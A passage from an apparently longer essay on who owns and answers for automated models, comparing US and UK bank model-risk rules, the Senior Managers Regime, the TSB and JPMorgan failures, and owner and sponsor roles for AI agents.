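On 17 April 2026 the American regulators withdrew SR 11-7 and replaced it with much looser guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the withdrawn documents, including the examiners' handbook. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not contain the term "model owner". Banks are instead supposed to identify the people responsible for the main tasks, from development to monitoring. A bank could do this by naming a different person for each task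 and nobody for the model as a whole.

The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They kept the idea of effective challenge, but they now treat the rigour of a validation as more important than where the validators sit in the organisation. This may well spare a small bank with a few simple models a lot of pointless paperwork. In a large trading business, however, a validator who reports to a trader faces the kind of pressure that JPMorgan's modeller was asked to apply.

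The definition of a model now excludes simple arithmetic calculations, "such as those found within spreadsheets", and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it applied statistical theory, even though its mistake was simple arithmetic. The definition would exclude a program like Robodebt's, which divided annual income by 26.

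Generative AI and AI agents are also outside the guidance, because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. The regulators told banks to use their existing risk management to decide what controls these systems need, and promised to ask the industry for information about the systems.

### What British banks expect of an owner

Britain's equivalent is stricter and more specific. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks and building societies that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, and it covers all of their models, including those they buy.

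A bank has to document an owner for every model. The owner is accountable for ensuring that:

- someone monitors the model's performance against limits that the board has approved;
- the model is in the right tier, a rating based on how complex it is and how much depends on it;
- it has had the validation that its tier requires, and the validators have the information they need;
- its entry in the bank's inventory is accurate and up to date.

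The inventory records what the model is for, how staff actually use it, its assumptions and limitations, the validators' findings and any repairs still to be made. Separate documentation must cover the data, the method, the tests and any adjustments based on expert judgement, in enough detail for an outside expert to understand the model and reproduce its results. This demanding standard might have exposed the error in JPMorgan's spreadsheet, because an expert who recalculated the rate changes from a written description of the method would have got answers twice as large.

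Validators review each model again on a schedule that depends on its tier, and after a material change. Banks also have to decide in advance the minimum acceptable performance and what happens when a model falls below it. If staff keep correcting a model's output by hand for a long time, that should also trigger a review, since it suggests that the model itself is wrong.

The table compares these rules with the two American versions.

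| | US guidance, 2011 | US guidance, 2026 | British principles, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner for each model | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, documented for every model |
| Validators' independence | Encouraged, with more separation giving stronger incentives | Enough to stay objective | Separate reporting lines from developers and owners |
| Who can restrict a model | Control staff | Not specified | The bank's risk controls and approval authority, under written procedures |
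| Fixed rules and spreadsheets | Sound risk management still expected, under the OCC's handbook | Excluded if there is no theory behind them | Documented controls; complex, important ones may need the full treatment |
| Generative AI and agents | Not addressed separately | Excluded | Included if they meet the definition of a model |

British validators make recommendations to the person or committee that approves models, and they must be able to take their concerns to the board. The owner has no express power to suspend a model, though an owner who runs the business concerned can presumably tell staff to stop relying on it. The regulator allows the owner to also be the model's developer or user. This is sensible for minor models, but it makes the validators' independence more important.

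British bank regulation handles fixed rules better than Australia's AI policy, which would probably miss a scheme like Robodebt. A British bank that ran such a calculation would at least need documented controls over it.

The Prudential Regulation Authority softened one point in its *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), which state that meeting these expectations is not a condition for getting permission to use an internal model.

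### Models that change faster than their checks

Banks have not fully carried out the British principles. The Prudential Regulation Authority met 21 firms in October 2025 to discuss AI and machine learning. Its slides for the meetings, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), report that some banks had a policy of treating every AI model as at least moderately complex but had entered AI models in their inventories as simple. A model in too low a tier gets less validation than it should, and the owner is responsible for putting it in the right tier. Other inventory entries were inaccurate or missing.

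Timing was another problem because some models recalibrate themselves as new data comes in, and can drift far from the version the validators approved without anyone making a single material change. The regulator suggested adding up the small changes. It also warned that checking such a model every six months might be too slow, and that its performance could collapse abruptly, leaving little time to repair it. Banks should therefore consider approving a fallback model in advance and, in extreme cases, having a "kill switch".

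A bank's model owner who has an approved fallback ready can stop the main model without stopping the business. This arrangement is more practical than most rules for government models, which don't cover what happens after a model is switched off. An official who switches off a benefits model has to find another way to decide claims, and if there isn't one, the official has a strong reason to leave a doubtful model on.

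Owners may also understand their models less well than they think. Banks often use statistical techniques to show which inputs matter most to an AI model's predictions. The regulator's researchers found that these techniques can rank inputs wrongly when the inputs are correlated, as they usually are in real data. In a lending model, for example, income and house price tend to rise together, so the technique may attribute the influence of one to the other. An owner could then in good faith sign off a wrong explanation of why the model rejects applicants.

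The Bank of England (2026) summarised three discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said their usual approach to validation would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. Validators have traditionally tried to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is not realistic for the largest models. The participants wanted to put more effort into testing and monitoring results and limiting what the systems can do. They also doubted that human review of an agent's decisions would work in practice. Even so, most did not want detailed new rules for AI, and several praised the existing principles as pragmatic.

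### The Senior Managers Regime

A model owner in a bank answers to the bank, but since March 2016 Britain's Senior Managers Regime has also made the most senior bankers answer personally to regulators. After the financial crisis, regulators had struggled to hold individual executives responsible for decisions that had passed through many committees. Parliament created the regime to solve this "problem of many hands".

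Regulators must approve each senior manager before the manager takes up the post. The bank submits a written statement of the manager's responsibilities and a map showing how all the senior managers' responsibilities fit together, so that every area has a responsible manager. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine the manager responsible for the area where the breach occurred or ban that manager from senior jobs in the industry. To do so, they have to show that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken.

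The regime applies to models through SS1/23. A bank must give a senior manager overall responsibility for how it manages the risks of its models, and record this in the manager's statement. The manager's duties may include ensuring that validation is independent, reading the results and acting promptly on problems. The owners, developers and users of each model remain responsible for their own parts.

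The "reasonable steps" standard makes the regime fairer than Bovens's hierarchical strategy. Senior managers are not liable just because a model failed. They have to be able to show what questions they asked and what they did about the answers. This encourages them to look for problems, but also to create a paper trail, which does not necessarily show that they thought carefully.

Fines under the regime have been rare. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The next well-known case, at TSB, concerned a computer system. Neither case was about a model, so it is still largely unknown how regulators would judge whether a manager responsible for one had taken "reasonable steps".

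When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, a large majority of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved people's behaviour. But firms have an interest in telling their supervisor that its rules work, and the survey could not show whether banks made fewer serious mistakes as a result. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed to simplify the regime, and the Treasury aimed to halve the burden on firms. The proposals would mainly change approvals and paperwork, and would keep personal accountability.

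### TSB's failed migration

TSB had been part of Lloyds Banking Group, and it continued to rent Lloyds' computer system after the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015. Sabadell's technology company, Sabis, built a replacement and was going to run it. Over a weekend in April 2018, TSB moved its customers' records to the new system. The records transferred intact, but the system did not work properly. Many of the bank's 5.2 million customers could not use their accounts online or by phone, and branches also had problems. TSB did not return to normal until December.

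Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. He was the senior manager responsible for the bank's dealings with Sabis on the migration. The regulator found that he had not ensured that TSB kept reassessing Sabis's ability to do the job, and that he had not obtained enough assurance that Sabis was ready to run the system. Sabis depended on dozens of other suppliers, which made its own promises less reliable.

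Abarca did not build the system, the board decided to go ahead, and regulators did not fine the chief executive, Paul Pester, who left in September 2018. But Abarca had the time, seniority and technical knowledge to question Sabis much more closely, so he does not seem to be a case of Elish's moral crumple zone. The regulator fined him for failing to find out something that it was his job to find out, which is consistent with Thompson's argument about ignorance.

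Abarca's case is relevant to anyone who owns a model that someone else built. Australian officials who use Microsoft's AI tools and British bankers who buy a credit model also depend on a supplier for information and answer for the result. Abarca's supplier belonged to the same group, which made this harder because demanding proof from a sister company can seem unnecessary or impolite.

### Owners in other companies

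Most companies have no regulator that asks who owns their models. Many that want a framework use ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard published in December 2023. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. The standard requires senior management to assign responsibilities and authority for AI, and it includes controls on assessing a system's effects and letting staff report concerns. It does not require one named person to be responsible for each model. A company could therefore be certified with a committee responsible for all its AI, as long as it documented and followed this arrangement.

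A certificate is much stronger evidence that a company has procedures than that those procedures catch mistakes. There is little research on whether models go wrong less often in companies with named owners, and the comparison would be difficult because companies rarely publish their inventories or their failures. The British regulator's findings suggest some caution about owner fields, since even banks with specialist staff and close supervision had inaccurate entries.

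Some companies now name two people for an AI agent rather than one. An agent may have its own account, as an employee does, with permission to read files, send messages or place orders. Microsoft's identity software, Entra, distinguishes an agent's owner, who manages its technical settings, from its sponsor, who is accountable for its purpose and for whether it should keep its access. These roles resemble the technical owner and policy owner in the invented council.

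A sponsor solves a fairly mundane problem that could become serious. Suppose a purchasing manager sets up an agent to reorder office supplies and then leaves the company. The agent keeps its account and goes on ordering. The technology department doesn't know whether the orders are right, and nobody in purchasing knows the agent exists. If the company has to record a sponsor, and find a new one when the manager leaves, it will at least ask someone whether the agent should still be running.

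It is much less clear whether a sponsor can supervise an agent's daily work. A person who sponsors dozens of agents, each taking thousands of actions, can check only a few of those actions. A sponsor is probably more useful for larger decisions, such as what an agent may spend, which systems it can reach and when to turn it off. There is not yet good evidence on whether sponsors make these decisions well, because the practice is so new.

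### The five questions

At TSB, Abarca was the designated person, and his responsibilities were on record with the regulator before the migration. At JPMorgan, it is unclear who, if anyone, was the recorded owner of the new VaR model, although the 2011 guidance called for one. The modeller who built the model worked for a trader with an interest in the result.

JPMorgan's validators themselves warned that the spreadsheet process was error prone, but they approved the model anyway. They did not know about the faulty formula. The regulator criticized Abarca for missing warnings that he would have found if he had examined Sabis more closely.

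**Could they stop the system?** The validators could have withheld approval. The Chief Investment Office could easily return to the old model at any time because it was still available, and it eventually did. Abarca could not cancel the migration alone, but he could have told the board that he lacked proof that Sabis was ready, which would have made it hard for the board to go ahead. Once the records had moved, there was no similarly easy way to go back.

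JPMorgan disclosed its return to the old model 101 days after it had adopted the new one. Treating this as the time it took to respond to a warning is generous, because the validators had said that the process was likely to produce errors, not that it had produced one. For TSB there is no clear date from which to start counting. The faults were obvious as soon as customers tried to log in, and the bank took about eight months to fix them.

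JPMorgan's board halved Dimon's pay for 2012. Drew left the bank and gave up two years' pay. In January 2013, the bank agreed to consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the OCC that required it to improve its controls, and later that year it paid regulators about $1 billion in fines. Abarca paid his fine about five years after the migration. It was much smaller than TSB's. His is the only case examined here in which a regulator fined a named individual for failing to oversee an automated system.
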